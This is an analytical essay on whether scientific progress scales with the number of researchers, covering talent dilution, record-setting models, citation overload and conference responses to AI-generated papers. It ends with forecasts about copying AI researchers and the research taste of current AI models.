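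The two studies also cover different lengths of time. Cole and Meyer compared recruits who entered the same discipline within 12 years of one another, while the other study spans a century. Over a century, the problems change, and the people who decide who was first-rate look back on the whole period with limited space. A mathematician in 1890 might have needed a better theorem to win the same recognition as one in 1820. If so, a constant supply of talent would produce both results, because the number of scientists above a fixed low bar would grow linearly while the number above a rising bar would grow slowly.

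To settle the question, someone would have to apply a high, fixed standard to a growing field. Citations are a poor basis for that standard because a field with ten times as many papers also has about ten times as many references to distribute, so a threshold of 100 citations may become easier to reach. The two-journal limit in Cole and Meyer's study partly corrected for this.

### Counting records

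Some subjects have a fixed measure of performance, such as the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, used such measures to study 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets include superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. They counted an attempt as a record if it beat every earlier attempt at the same task.

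A logarithm appears here without any decline in ability. Suppose that equally able people make independent attempts and never learn from one another. The first attempt is bound to be a record, the second has a one-in-two chance, the third one in three, and so on:

expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows as the natural logarithm of n. It comes to about 10 records in 10,000 attempts and 14 in a million. If a first-rate result is one that surpasses everything before it, one would expect Rescher's rule to hold in a field that always draws on the same range of talent and never builds on earlier results.

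Real records accumulated faster than this in all nine datasets, but more slowly than the number of attempts. Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which some people start from scratch and others improve one component of the current best solution. In this model, the number of records grows roughly as n/ln n when the number of attempts, n, is large. Between 10,000 and a million attempts, the number of records would increase 67-fold, compared with tenfold if it grew as the square root of n.

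This doesn't refute the important-output claim, because most of the records in the model are small refinements. The records set by people who start afresh grow only as the logarithm of n. The model therefore contains something like Rescher's scale, in which minor advances nearly keep pace with effort and radical ones fall far behind. However, the slow growth of radical advances is partly an assumption, since the model's radical innovators make fresh random draws that don't depend on earlier work. The data give firmer evidence about timing. Records came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take. Nineteenth-century science, with its uneven supply of first-rate contributors, may have advanced similarly.

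### A square root without weaker scientists

Researchers who do learn from one another can still produce a square-root law, because learning takes time. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models N equally able researchers on a single ladder of knowledge. Each acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. A researcher who acts while on the highest occupied rung discovers the next one, and a researcher who acts while lower down moves up to the highest occupied rung.

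Start with one researcher in front. The chance that the next person to act is the leader is 1/N. If it is someone else, that person catches up, and the chance of a discovery on the following action rises to 2/N, then 3/N, and so on. The chance that n actions pass without a discovery is

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N)

The same formula describes how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday, and the answer there is far smaller than the number of days in a year. Here the average wait is about √(πN/2) actions. Since the community takes N actions per unit of time, it climbs at a speed of

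√(2N/π) rungs per unit of time

A community of 100 climbs 8 rungs and one of 10,000 climbs 80. About 8% of actions are discoveries in the smaller community but only 0.8% in the larger one, because nearly everyone there is catching up. Nunn and colleagues connect this with Price's law, since the group at the front grows to about √N members before the next discovery. But its members have no special talent, and its membership keeps changing.

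Growth helps even less when researchers don't know who is ahead. In a second version of the model, they divide their time between discovering and copying a colleague chosen at random. If they spend half their time on each, two researchers climb 0.72 rungs per unit of time, and even a very large community cannot exceed about 1.36.

Both versions put everyone on one ladder, whereas real fields divide into specialities. If the 10,000 researchers formed 100 groups of 100, each with its own ladder, every group would climb 8 rungs and the total would be 800 instead of 80. Price observed that papers at the research front cite one another in clusters, each the work of roughly 100 authors. A field that grows by adding clusters of this size could progress in proportion to its number of researchers. Existing fields probably don't divide so neatly. A study by Chu and Evans, cited by Nunn and colleagues,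 found slower progress per researcher in larger fields, even among equally mature ones.

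## Does average quality fall as a field grows?

In the models of Nunn and colleagues, larger communities became less efficient even though all their members were equally able. Talent is diluted only if newcomers are weaker, which happens when a field recruits the best people first and then grows faster than the pool it recruits from. American research has probably grown this way since 1960. The most detailed estimate is that researchers' average ability roughly halved, which would account for a little under half of the fall in progress per researcher.

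### Recruiting from the top down

Suppose that P people could work in a field and that their ability has a heavy tail with tail index a. The number of people with ability above x is then

P × (x₀/x)^a

where x₀ is the lowest ability in the pool. If the field hires the N most able people, its weakest member is at the level where this number equals N:

weakest member's ability = x₀ × (P/N)^(1/a)

In a power law, the average of everyone above a given level is a/(a − 1) times that level, provided that a is greater than 1. The field's average and total ability are therefore

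average = a/(a − 1) × x₀ × (P/N)^(1/a)

total = a/(a − 1) × x₀ × P^(1/a) × N^(1 − 1/a)

With a fixed pool, average ability falls as N^(−1/a) and total ability grows as N^(1 − 1/a). If people produce in proportion to their ability, this total is the field's quality-weighted research effort, which is the number of researchers with each weighted by productivity. The table shows a pool of a million people with a = 2 and a lowest ability of 1.

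| Researchers (N) | Weakest member | Average ability | Total ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 2,000,000 |

Each hundredfold expansion cuts the average to a tenth and so multiplies the total by only ten, which means the total grows as √N. This resembles the eminence claim but differs from it. Exactly 100 people in this pool have an ability above 100, and even the smallest field includes them all. If eminence means an ability above 100, the number of eminent researchers stays at 100 however large the field becomes.

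The square root holds only when a = 2. With a = 3, a hundredfold expansion cuts the average to about a fifth and multiplies the total by 22. With a = 1.5, the average drops to about a twentieth and the total grows less than fivefold. Dilution is worse when ability is more unequal (lower a), because the people at the top have a larger share of the pool's total ability and the field already employs them. At a = 1, the value that matches Lotka's exponent of 2, the total grows only as the logarithm of N.

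Nobody has measured *a* for ability. Counts of papers suggest values between 1 and about 2.4, but they also reflect luck, seniority and large laboratories. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a personal factor, Q, for physicists and found a fairly modest spread. If everyone in the pool differed only as much as those physicists do, expanding a field from the top 100 of a million people to the top 10,000 would cut the average by about 44%, not 90%. The real fall would probably be larger, because the physicists had already passed through years of selection and the whole pool must vary more than they do.

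If a field hires without regard to ability, there is no dilution. In the example, its average ability would be 2 at any size. But 100 people hired this way would have a total ability of about 200, while the best 100 in the pool have 20,000. Selective hiring gives a higher total at every size until the field has hired the whole pool, so it is better even though the average falls as the field grows. The weaker people it hires later still add to the total. With a = 2, the weakest member always has half the average ability of the field.

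### Mistakes, pay and new sources of talent

Recruiters rank people imperfectly, so some of the best candidates are far down the list and join only when the field expands. With a perfect ranking and a = 2, the ability of the person in place k is proportional to k^(−1/2), and a hundredfold expansion cuts average ability to a tenth. If ranking errors made expected ability fall only as k^(−1/4), the average would fall as N^(−1/4), and the same expansion would cut it to about a third.

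Leading universities seem to be good at judging talent. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that the MIT admissions committee's rankings of applicants to its economics PhD predicted their later research success very well. Controlling for these rankings removed a substantial part of the gap in research success between graduates of elite and other programmes, so some of the elite programmes' record comes from the students they choose. If such a programme expanded by going further down its list, it should expect weaker students on average.

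Pay affects dilution by changing P, the pool of people who would accept a job in the field. If higher pay doubled the pool while the number of posts stayed the same, the average would rise by 41% with a = 2. If the field doubled its posts as well, the average would not change. Admitting people whom a field used to exclude also enlarges the pool, and immigration can too. A profession that had hired only men could double in size without dilution by opening to women, if as many able women as men wanted to join.

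Better training raises the ability of everyone in the pool instead of adding people to it. When a = 2, training would have to make people 41% more productive to cancel the dilution from doubling the pool, and ten times as productive to cancel the dilution from a hundredfold expansion.

### American researchers since 1960

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how far the average ability of American researchers fell between 1960 and 2017. Ekerdt and Wu counted people as researchers if they had a degree, worked in or close to science and engineering, and gave research or development as their main activity in the National Survey of College Graduates. The survey began only in 1993, so they used it to estimate the share of researchers in each occupation and combined those shares with census data going back to 1960.

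| Share | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a degree | 10.5% | 37.0% |
| Graduates who are researchers | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Workers who are researchers | 0.6% | 1.4% |

No survey had tested researchers' ability throughout this period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. When an occupation recruits from further down the range of ability, its members' pay should become more unequal, and pay did become much more unequal among both researchers and other graduates. Also, researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving were weaker than average.

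Ekerdt and Wu then built a model in which people decide whether to go to college and, if they do, whether to become researchers. They chose the distribution of abilities that best reproduced the pay data. In this model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49%. Nearly all of the fall came from the growth of college education, which brought in less able students. Graduates' career choices slightly offset the fall, because research employed a smaller and somewhat more select share of graduates in 2017 than in 1960.

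The formula for top-down recruitment gives a similar figure if selection happens at college entry. The share of workers with degrees grew 3.5-fold, which would reduce average ability by 47% with a = 2. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since Ekerdt and Wu assumed lognormal abilities. They avoided the power laws common in this kind of model because they wanted to estimate the strength of selection from the data, and a power law would have fixed it in advance.

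To find out how much weaker entrants matter for progress, they used a standard equation from the economics of growth:

new ideas per year = A^φ × Z

Here A is the stock of existing ideas and Z is the quality-weighted research effort. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Ekerdt and Wu measured A by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In their main example, A grows by a steady 1.5% a year while the number of researchers grows by 2.6%, so progress per researcher falls by 2.6% a year. A 49% fall in average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, or 46% of that decline. Adjusting for the fall in ability raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07, so existing knowledge no longer seems to make discovery harder in absolute terms.

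The 46% estimate is sensitive to how fast the number of researchers grew. Ekerdt and Wu also report that this number rose about sixfold, which implies growth closer to 3.1% a year than 2.6%. At 3.1%, weaker entrants would account for about 37% of the decline.

In their model, this part of the decline is temporary. Dilution depends on the share of the workforce in research, so it stops when that share stops rising, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. With population growth of 1% a year, the change in φ raises the model's long-run growth in income per person from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

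### Is pay a good guide to ability?

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that selection caused all of the increase in pay inequality among graduates. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so other forces probably contributed. In a newer version of the study, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate the fall in ability at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 and report how strongly it depends on each input. If a tenth of the increase in inequality among researchers and other graduates had another cause, the estimated fall would be about 45%.

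The estimate also covers only changes in who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu held the population's distribution of talent fixed and did not measure improvements in schooling. They compared today's researchers with the more select group that the same population would have supplied if college and research had stayed as small as they were in 1960. So the average researcher today isn't necessarily half as capable as one in 1960.

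Some evidence doesn't depend on pay. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on an armed forces aptitude test for two groups of young Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, the later group had lower and more varied scores. Other workers' scores didn't change in this way. Ekerdt and Wu also cite work by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato, who found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark fell substantially when a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment. Neither test measures research ability directly, but both results agree with the pay data.

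Patents are weaker evidence. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 42% fewer citations in their early careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-inventors. But in any one year, inventors who started earlier also have more experience, which Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge could explain some of the gap. They limited the data to each person's first ten years, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

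New sources of talent offset only a small part of the estimated fall in average quality. By Ekerdt and Wu's figures, immigrants rose from about 13% of American researchers in 1970 to 31% in 2021. When they allowed immigrants and other workers to differ in average ability, the estimated fall since 1970 was 31.7% instead of 37.6%. This adjustment probably overstates immigration's contribution, because it requires the average immigrant to have more research ability than 95% of people born in the United States. A similar calculation for gender and race left the overall estimate almost unchanged, at 53.1%.

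Many women who could become researchers still do not. About 7% of white male graduates worked as researchers in 2021, compared with about 3% of white female graduates. If more women with great research ability entered the field, it could grow with less dilution of talent than in the past.

### Counting researchers by what they cost

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research has become less productive. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in other industries, products and firms.

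These figures are an "effective number of researchers" rather than a headcount. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a wage, which gives, as the OECD explains, the number of scientists the money could have hired if none of it had gone on equipment and materials. For the American economy as a whole, they used the average pay of men with degrees as the wage.

The method corrects for some differences in quality. If one laboratory pays its scientists twice the average because they are twice as good, each counts as two. But the method doesn't correct for a fall in the average itself. Suppose a country has 100 researchers with an ability of 2 and later has 600 with an ability of 1, and a unit of ability always costs $50,000 a year.

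| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10 million | $30 million | 3-fold |
| Average wage | $100,000 | $50,000 | half |
| Effective researchers | 100 | 600 | 6-fold |
| Quality-weighted effort | 200 | 600 | 3-fold |

Dividing research spending by researchers' average wage gives the number of researchers, with no adjustment for the fall in their average ability. The right divisor would be the price of a unit of ability, but as Ekerdt and Wu point out, nobody can work that out from average pay without already knowing average ability. Using the pay of all male graduates does not help much either, because they estimate that most of the fall in researchers' ability came from the expansion of college, which also lowered the average ability of other graduates.

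Dilution still cannot explain most of the trend in chips. Even if the average ability of chip researchers had halved, the 18-fold increase in effective researchers would be a ninefold increase in effort adjusted for ability. Progress per unit of that adjusted effort would have fallen to about a ninth of its earlier level.

Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the think tank EIG, describes a study by Fort and co-authors of more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. Firms obtained at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and their ability to turn ideas into growth was fairly stable. Unless the typical patent has become less valuable, these findings conflict with explanations based on harder problems or weaker researchers. They also leave slow growth across the whole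 economy unexplained.

### Other reasons for falling output per researcher

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers but its output rises by only 41%, so output per researcher falls by 29%. If the cause is dilution, the original researchers produce as much as before and each newcomer produces 41% as much as they do. If the cause is duplicated work, the newcomers are as able as the original researchers, but everyone's useful output falls by 29% because people repeat one another's findings. If the problems have become harder, the fall would have happened even without the newcomers.

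Longer training alone would have to be extreme to have such a large effect. A researcher who used to work from 25 to 65 would have to start at about 37 to lose 29% of a career. But a growing body of knowledge can also force people to specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams, which may have a larger effect than the lost years.

| Cause | Whose output falls | Effect if the field and its talent pool both double |
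|---|---|---|
| Weaker recruits | Average falls because of newcomers | None |
| Duplicated work | Everyone's | Output per researcher falls |
| Harder problems | Everyone's | None from size itself |
| Longer training | Later generations' | None from size itself |

The last column shows the difference between dilution and duplication most clearly. Duplication, which economists represent with the parallelization exponent λ, depends on the number of researchers, whereas dilution depends on their number relative to the pool. Ekerdt and Wu add that weaker recruits make researchers' pay more unequal but duplication does not, which is why they could estimate dilution without knowing λ.

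The effects of harder problems and longer training are more difficult to separate, because both increase as knowledge accumulates. One could follow researchers of the same age and training as they move between old and new fields. If they become more productive in new fields, a likely cause is that the old fields have fewer easy problems left. If the improvement occurs mainly among people with little specialized training, the amount one must learn to work in the old fields is a better explanation.

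Cole and Meyer's finding that young physicists were no weaker in a hiring boom doesn't rule out the slower decline that Ekerdt and Wu estimate. At 1.2% a year, average ability would have fallen by only about 13% over the 12 years that Cole and Meyer studied, which a test based on a single citation could easily miss.

### When readers cannot keep up

A field's new work can have less influence even if its researchers are as good as ever, because they publish papers faster than anyone can read them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of papers published with how unequally citations were distributed and how much the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next.

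In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of leading papers changed less. The most-cited 1% of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were less likely to displace earlier work or ever become highly cited, and those that did become highly cited rarely did so by gradually gaining readers.

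Chu and Evans attribute this to overloaded readers and reviewers falling back on work that everyone knows, which is similar to Dahis's explanation for the concentration in economics. When many new ideas compete at once, none may attract enough attention to develop. Better recruits would not solve this problem, and they could make it worse if they wrote even more papers.

Age is another possible explanation, because fields usually grow as they get older. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. Concentrated citations would then result from the field's success, and might even help it grow. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule this out. Citations also measure attention more directly than progress, so a stable list of most-cited papers could mean either that good new ideas go unnoticed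 or that the old ones are still the most useful.

If readers' limited attention restricts how often papers are cited, a fall in citations is poor evidence that researchers have become weaker. Two equally good papers could have very different influence if one appeared in a field with 1,000 papers a year and the other in a field with 100,000.

### Twice as many papers in a year

In theoretical computer science, papers are now multiplying much faster than researchers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. Training a theorist takes years, so the number of qualified people cannot have doubled in that time. Either the usual authors submitted more papers or people from outside the field joined them.

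In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organizers attribute the change to AI tools, which they say have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problems or why they matter. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

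Reviewers' time has not grown to match. If three of the 99 members of STOC's program committee read each paper, every member would have about 50 papers to read instead of 24. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions and received more, even with a new limit of five papers per author. That limit also cuts off the upper tail of Lotka's distribution, since nobody can submit dozens of papers however fast AI produces them.

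Most of the other new rules are meant to make authors answerable for their work. Under STOC's call for papers, all listed authors must be human, and reviewers can see their names. Authors must post their papers publicly, disclose any substantive use of AI, and record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must give the talk personally and demonstrate their own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk.

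This differs from the dilution in the selection model, where weaker people join a field and produce weaker work. The program committee expects many more mediocre papers, but also papers with important results whose authors cannot answer basic questions about them. The average result could therefore improve while the average author's understanding gets worse, so judging one by the other would be misleading.

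STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027. A lower acceptance rate would not prove that the additional papers were worse, because a five-day conference has room for a limited number of talks and might have to reject more papers even if their quality had not fallen.

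## Would copying one strong AI researcher avoid the dilution?

Copying would avoid the fall in average ability, because every copy is as able as the original. A field that hires the best people first has to accept weaker recruits as it grows, but ten thousand copies of one AI researcher have the same average ability as ten. This is true even if the original is mediocre. Whether the copies would be better than the people a company could hire instead depends on how good the original is and how quickly human ability falls off below the best.

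The economist Robin Hanson explored this idea for human minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future in which firms can scan a person's brain and run the scan on a computer. Employers would want copies of whoever does each job best, so Hanson expects most workers to be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

AI companies already run many copies of a model at once, so they wouldn't need brain scans. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, who thinks the biggest innovations may come from only "double digits" of top human AI researchers. If an AI system could match one of them, its owner could run thousands or millions of copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly argues that soon after AI can do every part of AI research, companies will be able to run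 hundreds or thousands of times as many automated researchers as there are leading human ones.

Davidson's number is a guess. The comparison also assumes that each copy is as good as a leading researcher. A million copies of an average researcher would be a large workforce, but they wouldn't belong to the group Davidson had in mind.

### Copying Ava

An online debate about automated research centered on a thought experiment in which a top laboratory employs a talented engineer called Ava and has a machine that can duplicate her. The question was whether n copies of Ava would add more quality-weighted research effort than n newly hired engineers.

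The person who proposed the example thought that copying Ava would avoid the dilution. Hiring uses up a fixed pool of talent, so later recruits will tend to be less and less able than Ava. Her copies would all start with the same ideas and training, but engineers often retrain and come up with new ideas, so the copies could soon move into different subjects. On this view, a company that doubles an AI researcher's computing power can run twice as many copies and get nearly twice the research effort.

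A critic replied that two AI systems running in parallel lack the different ideas and backgrounds that two employees would have. A few copies of Ava might raise output in proportion to their number, the critic said, but a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots and nobody to notice them. Scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement rather than from a single genius. The critic also doubted that the number of copies was the right measure, because asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't make the final ideas five times as good. Ava's defender partly answered this by saying that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of repeating the same one.

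The defender was right that copying one strong researcher prevents dilution. The critic was mostly worried about a separate problem, that equally able researchers may share blind spots and duplicate one another's work.

The defender's argument also depends on the laboratory hiring the best people first, as in the selection formula. Random recruits would also be worse than Ava on average, but the gap wouldn't grow as the laboratory hired more people.

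### Ten thousand copies or ten thousand recruits

Suppose a company could hire the 10,000 best people in the world for a job, and rank them from best to worst. With a tail index of 2, a person's ability is proportional to r^(−1/2), where r is their rank. If the first person has an ability of 1, the fourth has 0.5, the hundredth has 0.1 and the ten-thousandth has 0.01. Their total ability is

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10,000 ≈ 198.5

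The best 10,000 people therefore supply about as much quality-weighted effort as 200 copies of the best one. Ten thousand copies would supply about 50 times as much.

If ability is proportional to r^(−1/4) instead, the ten-thousandth person has a tenth of the ability of the first. The total is then about 1,333, and copying gives only 7.5 times as much effort as hiring. In general, if ability is proportional to r^(−s), with s below 1, then for a large workforce of N

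gain from copying ≈ (1 − s) × N^s

The table shows the gain for workforces of different sizes. The formula doesn't work for s = 1, so the values for that case come from adding up the abilities directly.

| Workforce (N) | s = 1/4 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 50 | 1,022 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 500 | about 69,000 |

The gain from copying increases with the size of the workforce, because each new recruit is weaker than the last while every copy is as strong as the original. A small team gains much less from it. With s = 1/2, a company could get about a fifth of the effort of 100 copies by hiring the 100 best people.

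The last column (s = 1) corresponds to a Lotka exponent of 2, the value behind Price's law, and is the closest to Davidson's remark. The top 50 of the 10,000 people have 46% of the total ability with s = 1, but only about 6% with s = 1/2. The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with a few dozen people driving the biggest innovations, unless those innovations depend on much more than ability.

Copies may well avoid the dilution, but if the company ranks people by their records, part of the gap between the first person and the rest comes from luck and position, which a copy would not inherit. Suppose records fall with rank r as r^(−1/2), but only half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from ability. Expected ability then falls as r^(−1/4), and the gain from 10,000 copies drops from a factor of 50 to 7.5.

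| Share of the gap due to ability | Expected ability | Gain from 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| All | r^(−1/2) | 50 |
| Three quarters | r^(−3/8) | 20 |
| Half | r^(−1/4) | 7.5 |
| A quarter | r^(−1/8) | 2.8 |
| None | the same for everyone | 1 |

The gain would be only about twofold if records in the example were as noisy as the citations of single papers in Sinatra and colleagues' model, where about 18% of the variation came from the scientist.

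### How far ahead are the best AI researchers?

Nobody has measured how ability falls with rank among AI researchers. The available estimates come from small surveys and forecasters' judgement, and most concern research taste. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), produced by a group of AI forecasters, defines research taste as skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It treats taste separately from coding, which determines how fast a project can run experiments.

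The most direct estimate comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, an appendix to a scenario about AI progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everybody were as good as its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Better selection of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else if the two multiply.

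Only eight people answered, and they were acquaintances of the people asking. The colleagues they were judging may have succeeded partly because of luck or a well-placed team. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers.

A real company already has some excellent researchers, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold from raising everyone to the level of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume its current staff are halfway between those of the two imaginary companies. Halfway on a multiplicative scale means a factor of 2.5 (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25), and they give a range of 1.25 to 5.

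The AI Futures model assumes a similar spread. Its default settings give a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of a thousand, 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The model assumes taste is lognormal, which makes the average about 1.1 times the median. Replacing all thousand researchers with copies of the best one would therefore raise average taste about 3.4-fold. In the ranking example, 1,000 copies give a 4.2-fold gain with s = 1/4 and a 16-fold gain with s = 1/2, so the model is closer to the s = 1/4 case.

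| Comparison | Estimate | Range given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a company of the best researchers, relative to one of median researchers | 6.25 times | None | Survey with eight answers |
| Part of that difference due to selecting experiments | 3.25 times | None | Same survey |
| Speed of a company of the best researchers, relative to the present staff | 2.5 times | 1.25 to 5 | Judgement based on the survey |
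| Research taste at the 99.9th percentile, relative to the median | 3.7 times | None | Modelling assumption |
| Number of researchers behind the biggest innovations | "Double digits" | 10 to 99 | Davidson's guess |

The survey asked about the speed of progress, which is different from research effort. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5, for example, a company needs 39 times as much effort to progress 6.25 times as fast. One top researcher could therefore be worth dozens of median ones even if the difference in speed looks modest.

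Some forecasters explicitly convert ability into numbers of researchers this way. Suppose that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation does the same. Raising ability by one standard deviation is then equivalent to having three times as many researchers, and raising it by two is equivalent to having nine times as many. The conversion is reasonable for small differences in ability, but it may fail for large ones. If no number of average researchers could have found what one exceptional person found, then hiring more average researchers can't match what copying that person offers.

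Forethought's model compares the growth of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and doesn't estimate the gap between researchers. If AI research has become diluted, the growth in headcount overstates the growth of effort. Suppose the number of researchers rises by 20% a year and they come from a fixed talent pool with s = 1/2. Their total ability grows by only about 9.5% a year, so each percentage point of growth in real effort has produced about twice as much progress as one would calculate from headcount. Copies would then be more useful than Forethought's estimate implies. But it's plausible that high pay has enlarged the talent pool as fast as the field has grown, in which case the estimate would need little correction.

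The factor of 2.5 is for raising every researcher to the level of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that this is better than making every researcher a copy of the best, because different people have different blind spots. They make what they call a wild guess that the loss of diversity would multiply the speed of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. Combined with the factor of 2.5, this gives a range of 0.7 to 2.4. By their estimates, a company that replaced its staff with an equal number of copies of its best researcher might more than double its speed, or might slow down.

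They still expect AI researchers to speed up progress in AI software about 25-fold, but most of this comes from the researchers' speed and number rather than from escaping dilution. Working 30 times as fast as people gives a factor of 7, and running 30 times as many researchers gives another factor of 3. The company would get both by copying its existing staff, average researchers included. Copying the best researcher adds the factor of 2.5, before the penalty for lost diversity.

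### Which model would a company copy?

A company would presumably copy its strongest model, even if that model was unreleased. As of late 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't think any model has overtaken the best human AI researchers. In November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

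Their estimate of the date depends on the method. One version of their main model gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the median simulation among those where their model produced a speed-up of that size, the AI's research taste in September 2026 about matched a median researcher's.

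Lifland and colleagues inferred this estimate of taste from the speed of progress, using a model in which such a large speed-up by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance of happening. The model may therefore be wrong about what caused the speed-up. If AI coding tools helped more than the model assumes, the same speed-up would be possible with worse taste.

The speed-up itself is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, METR measured it with a score that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. On that score, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio between the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the questions were.

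If the best available model matches a median researcher, copying it would stop the dilution but would not produce an elite workforce. In the ranking example with s = 1/2, the middle person among the best 10,000 has 1.4% of the ability of the first. Ten thousand copies of that person are worth about 141 copies of the first, while the 10,000 people are worth about 198. Hiring is better than copying at this size because the group includes a few exceptional people.

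Copying catches up when the workforce reaches 20,000, where both options are worth a little over 280 copies of the first person, and it produces more beyond that. With s = 1/2, copies of the person ranked k produce more than the best people available once the workforce exceeds about four times k. Even a mediocre researcher is therefore worth copying if the company can run enough copies and their contributions add together. AI researchers would reach that point with fewer copies than in this example if each worked faster than a person.

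Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a superhuman AI researcher must match the best human researcher and also have enough breadth to match other top researchers with different skills. Copies of one brilliant specialist would fail this test in every subject outside the specialty. A general model may come closer to passing because it has been trained on many fields, but its owner would have to test it in each of them.

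### Solving problems and choosing them

An AI system can beat human researchers on a problem somebody else has defined and still be poor at choosing which problem to work on. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is an example.

Intelligibberish (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the model worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a less capable model to train a more capable one. The task had a clear measure of success, the share of the gap between training with weak supervision and training with correct answers that a method could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The nine copies, which shared their findings and code, closed 97% in five days for $18,000, or about $22 per hour of each copy's work.

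The same model, Opus 4.6, did no better than chance at judging which research was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals itself, from questions based on real human proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had, with high confidence, rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

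Other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only just above the 50% expected from guessing. Its score rose with longer thinking, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

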